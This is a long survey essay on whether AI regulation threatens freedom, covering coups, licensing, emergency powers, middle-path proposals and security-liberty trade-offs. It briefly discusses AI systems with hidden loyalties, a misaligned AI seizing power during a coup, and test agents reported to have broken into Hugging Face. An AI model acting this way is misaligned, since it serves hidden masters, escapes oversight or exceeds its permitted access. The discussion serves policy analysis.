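In a 2006 paper, Bostrom suggested that a country might use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subdue the rest of the world. Caplan replied that with modern communications no country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours is less sure. Its *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes a regime that must first dominate a large part of the world and then eliminate foreign competition, resistance at home, and political and social change. No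 totalitarian state has come close, but 80,000 Hours sees some chance that advanced AI, autonomous weapons and cyberwarfare will soon make this possible. The disagreement is largely about how long a lead in AI would last.

A ruler could end freedom in one country without conquering the world. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could seize power even in an established democracy. A president or general could replace staff with AI systems that obey one person rather than the law. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into a system, so that it serves its maker while the army using it believes it serves the army. Or a few people could keep the best AI for strategy, hacking and weapons design to themselves.

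The fewer helpers a coup needs, the less likely it is that one of them will stop it by refusing. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people and each has a 1% chance of refusing in a way that ruins it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the coup needs only ten people, the chance is about 90%. These figures are only illustrative, because real conspirators influence one another and recruit carefully.

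The calculation also shows a drawback of limiting access to AI, which looked attractive as an alternative to surveillance. Cutting the number of people with access to a dangerous system from a million to a thousand makes misuse by an outsider less likely, but it also leaves fewer people who can compare notes, notice that something is wrong and resist. For example, a government that confines the best AI to one secret project protects it from terrorists but also makes it much more useful for a coup.

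None of this favours inaction, because heads of AI companies could stage such a coup, as could heads of state and military officers. Voters can't remove the head of a company. But a private company can sometimes check a government, so the danger is greatest when one side controls everything. In early 2026, Anthropic was able to refuse to let the US government use its model for domestic surveillance because the government didn't own the model.

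Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules that forbid AI systems to assist in coups, audits that look for hidden loyalties, and sharing of powerful capabilities among several independent bodies. A legislature could require all of these, so this argument against concentrated power also supports some regulation. One reader replied to the paper that people worried mainly about rogue AI have a reason to care about coups too. Anyone who uses AI to seize power must trust it with the seizure and can't easily have humans supervise it at the same time, which would give a misaligned system an excellent opportunity to take power for itself.

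### Fear of catastrophe as a route to a world state

Caplan suggested that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for world government. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, has turned this into a religious argument. He suggested at Oxford in 2023 that perhaps people should fear a "one-world totalitarian state more than Armageddon", according to The New Republic's *What's Up With Peter Thiel's Obsession With the Antichrist?*.

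Thiel explained why in an interview recorded in October 2024, the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now*. In two stories from the early twentieth century, the Antichrist, the false saviour of Christian prophecy, comes to rule the world, but neither story convincingly explains how. Thiel thinks nuclear weapons later supplied an explanation, because people who are frightened enough of Armageddon will accept a ruler who promises "peace and safety".

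Thiel's argument doesn't depend on the theology. He takes Bostrom's two strongest remedies, global governance and extremely effective policing, and applies them to AI. To stop anyone from programming a dangerous system, he says, a government would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". Nobody could leave a world state with that power, and no rival could restrain it. Thiel also thinks stopping technology would be dangerous in itself, because people in a society without growth fight over a fixed amount of wealth, and their politics turn authoritarian.

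Thiel doesn't believe the choice is forced, though. He dislikes the postwar slogan "one world or none" because it makes a world state sound like the good option. Asking people to choose between Antichrist and Armageddon makes both options sound terrible, which he hopes will push them to look for a third. He only sketches this third option, in which countries keep trading but have people who distrust treaties negotiate them.

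Thiel's tone later became harsher. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) describes four lectures in which he called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist". He also saw the beginnings of a world state in tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions. In July 2026, he and Sam Wolfe published *The Pope and the Antichrist* in First Things, an essay mainly about the theology of Pope Benedict XVI. It lists AI among several dangers that frighten the young and warns of a "totalitarian peace and safety" before the end of the world, but it contains no argument about AI rules.

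Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, nonetheless reads the essay as a portrait of a technology and climate regulator, which fits the lectures better. He objects that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel's investments. The resemblance is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that Thiel's argument is wrong. Lichtenberg's more serious objection is that if everybody who proposes a rule is unknowingly serving the Antichrist, nobody can honestly discuss whether a particular rule is any good.

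The secular version also has problems. In the Hoover interview, Thiel argues that people should worry more about a world state than about Armageddon because hardly anyone worries about a world state. Neglect may be a reason to study a danger more closely, but it isn't evidence of how likely the danger is. And people have feared nuclear war for some eighty years without creating a world state. They got the United Nations and arms treaties between governments that remained independent.

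Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers critics who called another proposal, Plan A, a "global panopticon". Under that plan, the United States and China would each know where all the AI chips are, so that neither could cheat on an agreement to regulate AI. This is very different from a government watching everyone's keyboard. The post describes a Washington insider who was exasperated that people in Silicon Valley responded to what he considered obvious regulation with speeches about world dictatorship.

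The more serious worry is that a treaty could grow into a world agency that runs much of its members' domestic policy. Caplan describes how this might happen with environmental policy, if countries sign a broad treaty and use economic pressure on those that stay out. Miotti's proposed treaty on superintelligence also includes sanctions against outsiders. This is a reason to confine a treaty to a short list of activities and to let countries leave, but not to reject every treaty, still less a national law that binds a few companies.

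### Licences and who gets to hold the model

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, thinks that even national regulation can concentrate power badly. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably fail or backfire, and might undo some of the social progress of the Enlightenment. A general-purpose model, like a computer, has so many uses that its developer can't guarantee nobody will misuse it. A regulator who demands such a guarantee will end up restricting who may have the model. The licensed companies and the government then hold the full system while everybody else gets a limited product, a difference that matters more as AI becomes more powerful.

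Howard would rather regulate use than development. Howard's *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) puts the same distinction in terms of release and deployment. Releasing a model means giving other people its trained parameters and code, while deploying it means running a system that uses them. A law on deployment could, for example, punish a bank whose AI discriminates against borrowers and still leave anyone free to train or publish a model.

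Two other critiques of licensing support parts of this case. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress for an agency to license the most capable systems. Licences tend to protect companies that already have them, so such requests from market leaders deserve some suspicion. But the article still supports effective oversight of AI. AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* focuses on enforcement. Malicious developers can ignore a licence requirement, so the government would have to monitor data centres for large training runs. As training gets cheaper, it would have to monitor more and more computers, using "increasingly draconian" measures.

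Barnett and Miotti start from the same fact about falling costs but conclude that governments should act soon, while they need to watch only a few data centres. Which conclusion is right depends on whether people use the delay to prepare. If a licence keeps a dangerous capability rare for three years and hospitals, banks and power companies repair their systems in that time, the licence was useful even if it later becomes unenforceable. Otherwise, the government is left with a licensing system that no longer works and a temptation to extend the surveillance.

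Howard's preference for regulating use works well for harms that a court can punish or compensate afterwards, but badly for a catastrophe. If someone downloads a released model and secretly uses it to make a biological weapon, a law on deployment applies to them, but the police may learn about the weapon only when people fall ill. The absence of licensing also does not give everyone access to the best models. The United States has no general licence for developing AI, yet only authorised organisations can use Anthropic's Mythos, and the cost of building a frontier model already limits ownership to a few companies.

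Howard's argument comes closest of these to ruling out regulation of AI development altogether. It is strongest against rules that decide who may build or own a model, and much weaker against requirements to publish test results or report serious accidents, because those give the public more information about the companies without taking away anyone's model.

### Faster invention as protection

Maxwell Tabarrok goes further and doubts that slowing and policing technology makes people safer at all. In the essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, he adds antidotes to Bostrom's urn. Cheap vaccines and better protective equipment would blunt an attack with an engineered germ. Even easily made nuclear bombs would do less harm if people lived far apart. If every black ball has an antidote somewhere in the urn, safety depends on the order in which they come out. Tabarrok therefore wants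 many people to draw at once, so that a danger and its antidote may arrive together, and to draw quickly, so that any period without an antidote is short.

The first part of this helps less than one might expect. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, including one black ball and its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the black ball has a 50% chance of coming out before the antidote. The chance that it comes out in an earlier handful is still about 45% if they draw ten at a time, and about 25% if they draw fifty.

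Speed can help more by shortening the wait for an antidote. If society faces a 2% chance of disaster every year until it finds one, a ten-year wait carries a risk of about 18% and a five-year wait about 10%. But Tabarrok accepts that speed doesn't help if the black ball destroys civilisation immediately. An open society has no special protection against such a technology, and it can't learn from a mistake that ends it. Many experts fear this kind of mistake with superintelligence.

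His doubts about governments are more persuasive. A regulator that can't tell black balls from antidotes will slow both, and it may slow the wrong people most. Tabarrok argues that if the United Nations banned a cheap laser method of enriching uranium, companies that make fuel for power stations would obey, while North Korea might not. The June order against Anthropic had a similar fault, since it took the models away from people repairing software as well as from any attackers. Tabarrok adds that a world government would impose its errors on everyone, leaving no other country free to develop the antidote. He expects it to increase the overall risk of catastrophe.

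This argument counts against any rule that slows AI in general, and it is stronger when the regulator's judgement is worse. It is much weaker against a rule that delays one well-understood danger and lets research on defences continue. Tabarrok does not object to individuals avoiding work that seems obviously dangerous.

### Emergency powers before the emergency

World government may be centuries away, if it ever comes. Frazier, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in October 2026, warned of a more immediate danger, that state and federal officials may get used to emergency powers too early. Within weeks, California's governor was asking for such a power.

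Emergency laws let officials skip hearings and other safeguards because there is no time for them. When a flood or riot ends, so does the reason for skipping the safeguards. The risk of an AI catastrophe has no such end. If the mere possibility of disaster is enough to trigger emergency powers, officials can use them at any time and have no obvious point at which to give them up.

Waiting for an actual emergency is also risky, because an AI system that is copying itself onto other computers may leave only hours to respond. But California's governor is only asking for a power to use in future emergencies, whereas the federal government has already acted, issuing its June order against Anthropic without any law written for the purpose. Refusing to legislate would not have prevented that order, but a statute that required evidence of a specific and imminent danger, and a judge's approval within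 days, might have made it harder to issue.

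## The case for a middle path of early and limited rules

Advocates of a middle path think both earlier camps are right about the danger each fears most. They want legislatures to pass narrow rules early and to limit what the state itself may do with AI.

### Suleyman's narrow path

*The Coming Wave* (2023), by Suleyman and Bhaskar, is the best-known statement of this view. Suleyman, who went on to run Microsoft AI, observes that almost every important technology so far has become cheaper and easier to use, and then spread widely. He expects the same of AI and of synthetic biology, the design of new organisms. At a seminar he attended, a professor explained that a DNA printer costs a few tens of thousands of dollars and fits on a bench in a garage. The professor thought one person could probably already kill a billion people.

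Suleyman expects some governments to respond to such risks by watching everyone all the time. Others may try to ban the technology, but he doubts countries and companies will give up something so valuable. He also thinks societies without new technology tend to collapse. So his dilemma has three bad outcomes: catastrophe, a surveillance dystopia and stagnation. He calls the way to avoid all three the "narrow path", and he thinks it narrows as the technology becomes cheaper, more powerful and more common.

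The path also has no end. In a passage that Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman’s The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI* quotes, Suleyman writes that people must walk it "forever from here on out" and that one misstep is enough to fall. If the risk of a fatal misstep stays at 10% per decade, the chance of getting through a century is about 35%, and over a long enough time disaster becomes almost certain. But if the risk starts at 10% and halves every decade, the chance of never falling is about 81%. A middle path therefore has to keep lowering that risk.

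Suleyman's answer is "containment", the ability to monitor, limit and if necessary shut down a technology. He imagines layers of technical, social and legal measures that support one another. *AI's Wave*, a review by Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs in Issues in Science and Technology, goes through his ten steps. The technical layer is a huge programme of safety research, with audits to check that the safety measures work. Export controls would gain time. Critics of AI would help build it, companies would pursue a purpose besides profit, and governments would both develop technology and set standards. Treaties, a more cautious culture among researchers and a popular movement would add more layers. The tenth step is to make the other nine fit together.

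The first chapter of Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* is called "Containment Is Not Possible" and a later one "Containment Must Be Possible". Mitcham and Fuchs find the arguments for the first claim compelling and estimate that they fill three quarters of the book. They mainly object to the ten steps, many of which they consider naive and unrealistic. Suleyman likens the safety programme to the Apollo project, and they respond with the old question of why a country that can put a man on the moon can't end poverty. Brad Worley, an air force captain who reviewed the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, objects that Suleyman overstates the threat and proposes steps that Suleyman himself admits are unrealistic. Worley adds that Suleyman weakens his own appeal by describing failed attempts at containment, such as the Ottoman Empire's restrictions on printing.

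The two chapter titles are compatible if containment comes in degrees. Suleyman claims only that people can slow the wave for a time and in some areas, and governments have kept the ingredients of nuclear bombs scarce for eighty years. But the book gives no way to tell which areas those are. A forum post titled *Book review* points out that Suleyman explains at length why containment is hard in general but says little about whether some rules would be easier to enforce than others.

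Gardels argues in *Containing AI In Open Societies* that containment needs authorities that people accept as legitimate, but that the technologies to be contained weaken those authorities, for example by breaking up the public debate through which a democracy makes decisions. If Gardels is right, a middle path needs both a stronger state and a stronger public.

### Why liberty needs both a strong state and a strong society

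The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson had already made a general argument of this kind in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). They call the state "Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes. An Absent Leviathan, as in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, is too weak to keep order, and people live in fear of one another. Under a Despotic Leviathan, as in China after 1949, they live in fear of the state. People are free only under a Shackled Leviathan, a state strong enough to enforce the law in a society strong enough to control it.

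On a graph with society's power on the horizontal axis and the state's power on the vertical axis, the corridor is a strip running diagonally up from the bottom left. A country moves straight up and out of the corridor if only the state gains power, but moves up along it if both do. Acemoglu and Robinson call this race between state and society the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

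*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when language models placed countries on these two axes, most ended up where the theory puts them. The Congo scored about 3.2 for both state and society. Colombia, whose state Acemoglu and Robinson consider strong mainly on paper, came out closer to the corridor than expected. This is weak support for the theory, because the models had presumably learned about the book in training.

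The theory is still useful because it rejects the idea that every increase in state power costs some freedom. A law that lets a regulator inspect AI companies strengthens the state, but it can keep a country in the corridor if it also strengthens the people who check the regulator, for instance by making inspection results public and letting companies appeal to a court. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) similarly recommends judging each AI policy by whether it moves a country towards such a corridor or away from it.

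### How AI could push a country out of the corridor

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply the theory to artificial general intelligence, which they define as a system that does at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of mental tasks. They explain that the corridor is narrow because officials and citizens both keep trying to gain power, and because new technology can suddenly favour one side. AI could favour either officials or citizens.

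AI could favour the state by making it easier to watch and punish people. In 2022 Tesla had to recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers often do this and the police usually let it go, but regulators could see that the software did it in every car. If AI watched people as closely, a government could enforce every minor law against everyone. Bullock and colleagues also worry that automated agencies would leave decisions to the very few people who control the software.

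AI could weaken the state if individuals and private groups adopt it faster than governments do. Private users could create false identities and financial arrangements too complicated for any official to follow, and billions of AI agents acting for their users could produce more activity than an agency can track. Criminals or rebels could use the same tools to disrupt elections or organise an uprising. Bullock argues in *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI* that bad actors will "run circles around the government" if it adopts AI too slowly, but that adopting AI too fast and without safeguards invites surveillance.

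Society could also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need their citizens' labor. Even autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan had to educate their people, which helped both countries become democracies two generations later. A state that can replace its workers and officials with AI has less reason to care what they want. Elections would continue, but citizens would lose much of their bargaining power.

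Bullock and colleagues recommend technology that lets agencies analyse data without seeing anyone's private details, with exceptions only where defined by law. They want human officials to supervise AI systems and answer for what those systems do, and governments to prepare for advanced AI through forecasting and small local experiments. They also suggest that AI could help millions of people contribute to policy, which would strengthen society as well as the state.

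Most of this concerns how governments use AI. The paper covers much less about which systems a company may build or release, although it suggests limiting access to some dangerous capabilities, as governments already do in biotechnology. The theory also doesn't specify how wide the corridor is, so a country may not discover that it has left the corridor until its courts and newspapers can no longer object.

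### Amodei's limited rules

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published in January, Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) argues that voluntary measures by companies are not enough and that governments must bind everyone to some extent. But he wants governments to intervene "as surgically as possible", with simple rules that impose no more burden than necessary. He reasons that binding rules can destroy economic value, coerce sceptics who may turn out to be right, and often backfire when technology changes fast. He also thinks that people who demanded extreme measures in 2023 and 2024 without enough evidence helped cause a political backlash. He advises passing limited rules while finding out whether the evidence justifies stronger ones.

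In the essay, Amodei also proposes limits on governments. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic enemies. He names four tools of oppression: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and AI advisers that plan strategy. He would absolutely forbid governments to use mass surveillance or mass propaganda on their own people. He finds the other two harder to judge because a democracy may need them against an enemy, and he worries mainly that too few people would control them.

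Amodei has an obvious interest in this debate. The Decoder reports that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir. A company that already tests its models can comply with a testing law more cheaply than a newcomer can. However, Anthropic has lost government contracts because of its position on surveillance.

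*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) argues that essays by AI companies present the arrival of very powerful AI as the next stage of history, so futures in which it comes more slowly, or under different institutions, "simply do not appear". A policy may then look moderate to readers only because the essays leave out the slower options.

Amodei himself soon decided that the first rules were too modest. His later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for "more serious and binding regulation". His reason is that an earlier Mythos model had shown how dangerous frontier models could be to computer security. He wants outside experts to test every model above a certain level of compute for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that would speed up the other three. He would let the government block models that failed, with protections against political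 favouritism, much as the US aviation regulator can ground unsafe aircraft.

The same essay proposes new limits on the state. Governments could no longer buy personal data in bulk from companies and analyse it for domestic surveillance. Fully autonomous weapons would be illegal inside the country, and a court might hold an off switch for those used abroad. Anyone facing action by the government would have a right to AI advice at least as capable as the government's own. This right fits the corridor well, because citizens would get better tools whenever officials did.

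### Nielsen's doubts about the path

Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, shares the goal but doubts that anyone knows how to reach it. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) worries about "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap instructions that would let an ordinary person cause a catastrophe. He thinks scientists will probably discover some eventually and that superintelligence would speed up their discovery. He also thinks the power AI gives to whoever controls it matters more than whether people can keep control of it, which is the focus of much of the debate. Even a perfectly obedient system would be very dangerous in the hands of a cult like Aum Shinrikyo.

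*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) compares making AI safe with making matches safe. People dealt with the danger of fire through building codes, better materials, alarms and fire brigades, rather than by inventing a harmless match. By 2014 Americans were spending over $300 billion a year on fire safety. The equivalent for AI includes better defences, and law is only a small part of it. Safeguards inside a model are fragile. One group spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open-weight model so that it gave far more help with making pandemic agents.

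Nielsen's history of safety also shows a weakness in Amodei's comparison with aircraft. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in fifty years, and Nielsen thinks this happened largely because crashes are visible and quickly cost the airline money. Markets do much worse when harm takes decades to appear or falls on outsiders, as with asbestos and air pollution. He expects many of the harms of superintelligence to be of this kind. Regulators also learn from each plane crash, but they may not get the chance to learn from the worst AI accident.

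Nielsen admits that nobody is close to having a full programme. Monitoring has been important wherever people have made something dangerous safer, but it gives the watchers power over the watched. He would like the technology itself to prevent abuse, so that nobody has to trust the authorities. For example, a company that prints DNA could check encrypted orders for dangerous sequences without decrypting them. He doesn't think this is possible yet for surveillance in general, but he wants people to develop such ideas now, because a disaster would suddenly make politicians willing to try things they dismiss today.

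### Why early rules might prevent drastic ones

The argument for acting early is that modest rules now make drastic measures less likely later. Testing and security requirements may prevent some crises. If a crisis comes anyway, a government that already receives test results and accident reports can act against one model or company instead of shutting down everything, as it might without that information. If governments wait, they may also lose the means of control, as Barnett and Miotti warn.

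Suppose, using invented numbers, that without early rules there is a 20% chance of a severe AI crisis in the next decade, and that half of such crises lead to lasting emergency control. The chance of lasting emergency control is then 10%. If early rules cut the chance of a crisis to 15%, and only 40% of crises then lead to lasting emergency control, the chance falls to 6%. But the rules might also gradually grow into the same kind of control without any crisis. In this example, early rules reduce the overall chance of such control only if the chance of this gradual growth is below about 4%.

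Acting early also means acting with less information. The Collingridge dilemma, which Amodei cites, is that people can't foresee the effects of a technology until it is too late to manage them easily. Amodei says this is why Anthropic at first supported only laws that made companies disclose their safety tests and report serious incidents. Such a law is useful even if legislators have misjudged the danger, because it helps them discover the mistake.

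### Whether limited rules grow into broad ones

Someone who fears regulation could cite Amodei as evidence that requests for limited rules lead to requests for stricter ones. In 2025 his company supported disclosure laws, and by 2026 he wanted the government to be able to block a model. He adds that AI may one day resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments may then need even harsher measures. If supporters of limited rules keep asking for more, opponents can reasonably refuse the first rule.

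But Amodei had said in January that stronger rules should depend on stronger evidence, and he points to new evidence. The June order against Anthropic, which rested on export law, is a better example of a rule spreading to new purposes without new evidence. It also shows that a government without a suitable AI law may apply an old law beyond its original purpose.

Rules can also expand a great deal without threatening freedom. Fire codes cover almost every building, and many people dislike them, but a fire inspector has little power to silence a critic. Freedom depends less on the number of rules than on whether officials can use them arbitrarily.

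The objection would be stronger if regulators started blocking models for reasons outside Amodei's four risks, or if legislators kept lowering the compute threshold when nothing new had gone wrong. It would be weaker if they raised the threshold once models of a given size had proved harmless. The fourth risk needs the most watching because almost any model that is good at programming speeds up AI research, so a regulator could use that category to block nearly every frontier model.

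### Whether limited rules are too weak to matter

The opposite complaint is that rules like these are far too small for the problem. The forum reviewer calls Suleyman's advice "too ordinary" for the size of the challenge. Amodei concedes that disclosure laws and export controls "are not enough", and worries that governments' early actions are at least a year behind the technology. California passed a disclosure law in 2025, and the following year AI agents that OpenAI was testing still broke into Hugging Face. Such a law is meant to inform people and can't be expected to stop a break-in, which is why the critics consider it inadequate.

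Amodei's newer proposal addresses part of this with a rule that is both narrow and strong. It would apply to a handful of companies and four dangers, but it would allow the government to stop a release. It would still do little about a model that is already public or one built in a country without the rule.

The best evidence that limited rules are too weak would be a serious attack using a model that had passed every required test, or the appearance of equally dangerous models beyond the law's reach within a few months. A required test that led a company to fix or withhold a dangerous model would be evidence that the rules are strong enough. Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos after recognising the model's hacking skills comes close. Because the company acted voluntarily, the case shows that testing can find a danger, but not whether a law would make a less careful company act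 on it.

Both objections could also apply to the same law. Amodei says that Anthropic has seen this problem in its own voluntary safety policy. He thinks that when a company commits to a fixed list of requirements, the ones that hardly matter will very likely take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks will turn out not to be on the list. A company can rewrite its policy fairly easily, but a legislature that makes the same mistake may leave the useless requirements in place and add many more after the first disaster.

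## The case that security and freedom are wrongly set against each other

Suleyman, Amodei and other advocates of a middle path still treat security and freedom as two goods that a government has to balance. Their critics think this view is misleading. Lawyers and philosophers developed most of the objections after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when politicians talked constantly about striking a new balance between security and liberty. The objections apply fairly well to AI, and two computer scientists have since added one specific to it.

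### Who pays for a new balance

In *Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance* (2003), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron asks what people mean when they say that a new danger calls for a new balance. The image of balance treats liberty as a quantity that the government can reduce when danger grows. Waldron objects that civil liberties are largely rights, and a right should hold even when other people would gain from ignoring it. A suspect's claim to a fair trial doesn't weaken because crime went up last year. In *The Unbalanced Imagery of Anti-Terrorism Policy* (2009), Macdonald considers the reply that potential victims have rights too. They do, but the image of balance doesn't show which right should give way when two conflict.

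In the introduction to *Torture, Terror, and Trade-Offs* (2010), Waldron accepts that danger required the United States to search airline passengers differently and strengthen cockpit doors. But some measures are forbidden even if a community believes they are necessary, such as torturing prisoners or putting residents in camps because of their religion. A law that makes AI companies test their models is nowhere near that limit, but filming everyone at all times might be close to it.

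Waldron also asks who loses the liberty. Most people who say that "we" must give up some of our freedom for our safety give up very little themselves. Anti-terrorism laws mainly restrict a small group, often an ethnic minority, while everyone else gets whatever security the laws provide. Macdonald describes how, after the 2001 attacks, Parliament let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial, but not British ones. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled against this in 2004. One judge, Baroness Hale, reasoned that if Britain could manage without locking up its own suspects, it could not need to lock up the foreigners.

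The June order against Anthropic also sorted people by nationality. If the company had been able to check passports, it could have cut off only foreigners, and most American customers would have had little reason to object. Sagar's *Who Holds the Balance?* describes a remedy from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wants courts to be sceptical of restrictions on particular groups and to insist that the legislature formally approve any measure that limits liberty.

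The security gained in exchange may not be real either. Waldron points out that frightened people want their government to do something drastic, and may feel better once it has, whether or not the danger is any smaller. If it isn't, the majority has gained only reassurance from a minority's loss of liberty. If Anthropic is right that the flaws behind the June order were minor, the order added very little security, although the government's evidence might show otherwise.

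A harder objection is that nobody can enjoy any right without being alive and reasonably safe. Waldron (2009) addresses it in *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)* and admits that his earlier article had not dealt with it explicitly. The objection is clearly strong when the threat is extinction, but few policies are a choice between extinction and perfect safety. People who live with a 2% yearly risk of a disaster still have rights worth keeping, and they need a reason to give them up to cut that risk to 1%.

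### Oversight as the usual question

The legal scholar Daniel Solove makes a more practical point in *Nothing to Hide* (2011). Politicians often talk as if defenders of privacy wanted to abolish a security programme, when most of them want somebody to supervise it. They ask for a warrant from a judge, say, or a limit on how long officials can keep the data. The cost to security is then only the difference between the programme with supervision and the programme without it. Suppose that a programme would prevent 20 attacks a year if officials ran it as they liked, and 19 if they needed warrants. Someone who cites all 20 attacks as the price of warrants has made a mistake, because the price is one attack. (How many attacks real surveillance programmes prevent is a separate and much-disputed question.)

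California's governor wants the power to shut down dangerous AI agents. It is more useful to ask whether officials should have to publish their evidence and defend a shutdown order in court within a few days than to ask whether the state should have this power, which makes it sound as though a sceptic would leave a dangerous agent running. The review would take place after the shutdown, so it would not delay the state's response.

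Solove's argument works less well for Bostrom's "freedom tags". A judge grants a warrant against a suspect, but the tags are meant to find people whom nobody suspects yet. Courts could restrict what officials do with the recordings, but the cameras would still be on everyone. Lawfare's *Against a Crude Balance* observes that the image of a balance keeps coming back after people have rejected it, most vividly in arguments about surveillance. That is probably because better supervision does the least to reduce the conflict between security and freedom when surveillance covers everyone.

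### The security-liberty frontier

Two American law professors, Posner and Vermeule (2007), give the best defence of the trade-off in *Terror in the Balance*. They argue that governments should have wide latitude in an emergency and that judges should not second-guess governments' security policy. The core of the book is a graph with liberty on one axis and security on the other. Blackman (2011), in *The Social Cost Frontier*, compares its curve to the "guns and butter" curve in introductory economics, which shows how much a country can make of one if it makes a given amount of the other. A government on this security-liberty frontier can't get more of either without giving up some of the other, but a government below it can increase both.

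Some invented scores out of 100 show how this works for AI. Under "audited licensing", companies need a licence to train frontier models, and independent auditors check both the companies and the regulator.

| Policy | Security | Freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 40 | 90 |
| Badly designed monitoring | 50 | 50 |
| Audited licensing | 65 | 80 |
| Emergency control | 70 | 30 |

Licensing provides more security and more freedom than the monitoring, so nobody who cares about security and freedom has a reason to choose the monitoring. Choosing between licensing and emergency control does involve a trade-off, because emergency control provides 5 more points of security but 50 fewer points of freedom. Anyone who values a point of security at between 0.4 and 10 points of freedom would choose licensing. Someone frightened enough to value security more highly than that could prefer emergency control,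 and someone who values it less would prefer inaction.

If licensing is impossible, everybody who values a point of security at less than 2 points of freedom picks inaction, and everybody who values it at more picks emergency control. The monitoring is still an option, but it sacrifices so much freedom for so little security that nobody ranks it first. So the same people, with the same values, now face something very like a forced choice.

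The option also has to work. If anyone could download an equally dangerous model, licensing might score only 45 for security. At best, it would then tie with the two extremes in anyone's ranking. The case therefore depends on whether a government can find a policy like the one in the third row, and the answer will vary with the particular laws and technologies.

Posner and Vermeule grant that a government could sometimes improve security without reducing liberty, but they assume that advanced democracies "rarely overlook such opportunities". Macdonald finds this far too optimistic. Up to nine million shipping containers entered the United States in 2004, and nobody inspected 95% of them. Better port inspections would have made the country safer without noticeably reducing anyone's liberty. The British detention law, by contrast, took away liberty without a security reason that the judges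 could accept.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, recalls how the US government spent years restricting encryption, a technology that gave people both more privacy and more security. Officials feared that encryption would help criminals hide their messages, so the government restricted the export of encryption software and proposed that all encryption should have a back door for officials. It also opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the foundation of online banking and of digital security in general.

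Vermeule (2014), in *Security and Liberty*, replies that none of the critiques undermines the thesis, and he is right as a matter of logic. A policy that improves both security and freedom shows that the government was below the frontier, but there is still a tradeoff at the frontier itself. This makes the thesis much less useful to defenders of emergency powers, whose argument requires the government to be on the frontier already. That seems unlikely in AI policy. Kapoor and Narayanan complained in 2026 that there was still no concrete federal action on transparency, audits or legal protection for safety researchers, even though people who disagree about nearly everything else in AI support all three.

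Waldron's worry about minorities also applies to the table. A freedom score of 80 could mean that everyone loses a fifth of their freedom, or that one person in five loses all of it and the rest lose none. A government that looks only at the average would treat these two policies as equally good.

### What happens when people call AI an existential threat

Governments don't choose between security and freedom calmly. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde describe how an issue becomes a matter of security. Somebody with authority declares that something precious, such as the nation, faces an existential threat and that ordinary politics is too slow to save it. This declaration is a "securitising move", and it succeeds only if the audience accepts it. The issue has then been *securitised*, and the government can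 break rules that it would otherwise have to follow. On this theory, calling something an existential threat is a political act, and people can judge it as one.

Sinha's *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026) reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, in a month when fears about safety dominated public debate. Sinha thinks such language misdirects both public concern and the law. New Humanist adds that preventing extinction can become what psychologists call a sacred value, a commitment so absolute that people stop weighing costs against benefits. Experts who think this way might dismiss judicial review and expiry dates as dispensable. Leicht's *Locked Down* argues that frontier AI will be securitised whatever anyone prefers, because states are powerful and the risks to national security are real. Leicht worries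 that blind trust in the process would put the technology in the hands of intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees.

Zephyr Teachout argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that AI companies warn of catastrophe and then ask to be freed from existing law, including through immunity from the rules against collusion and a federal override of state laws. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) blames the fear of superintelligence for decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands.

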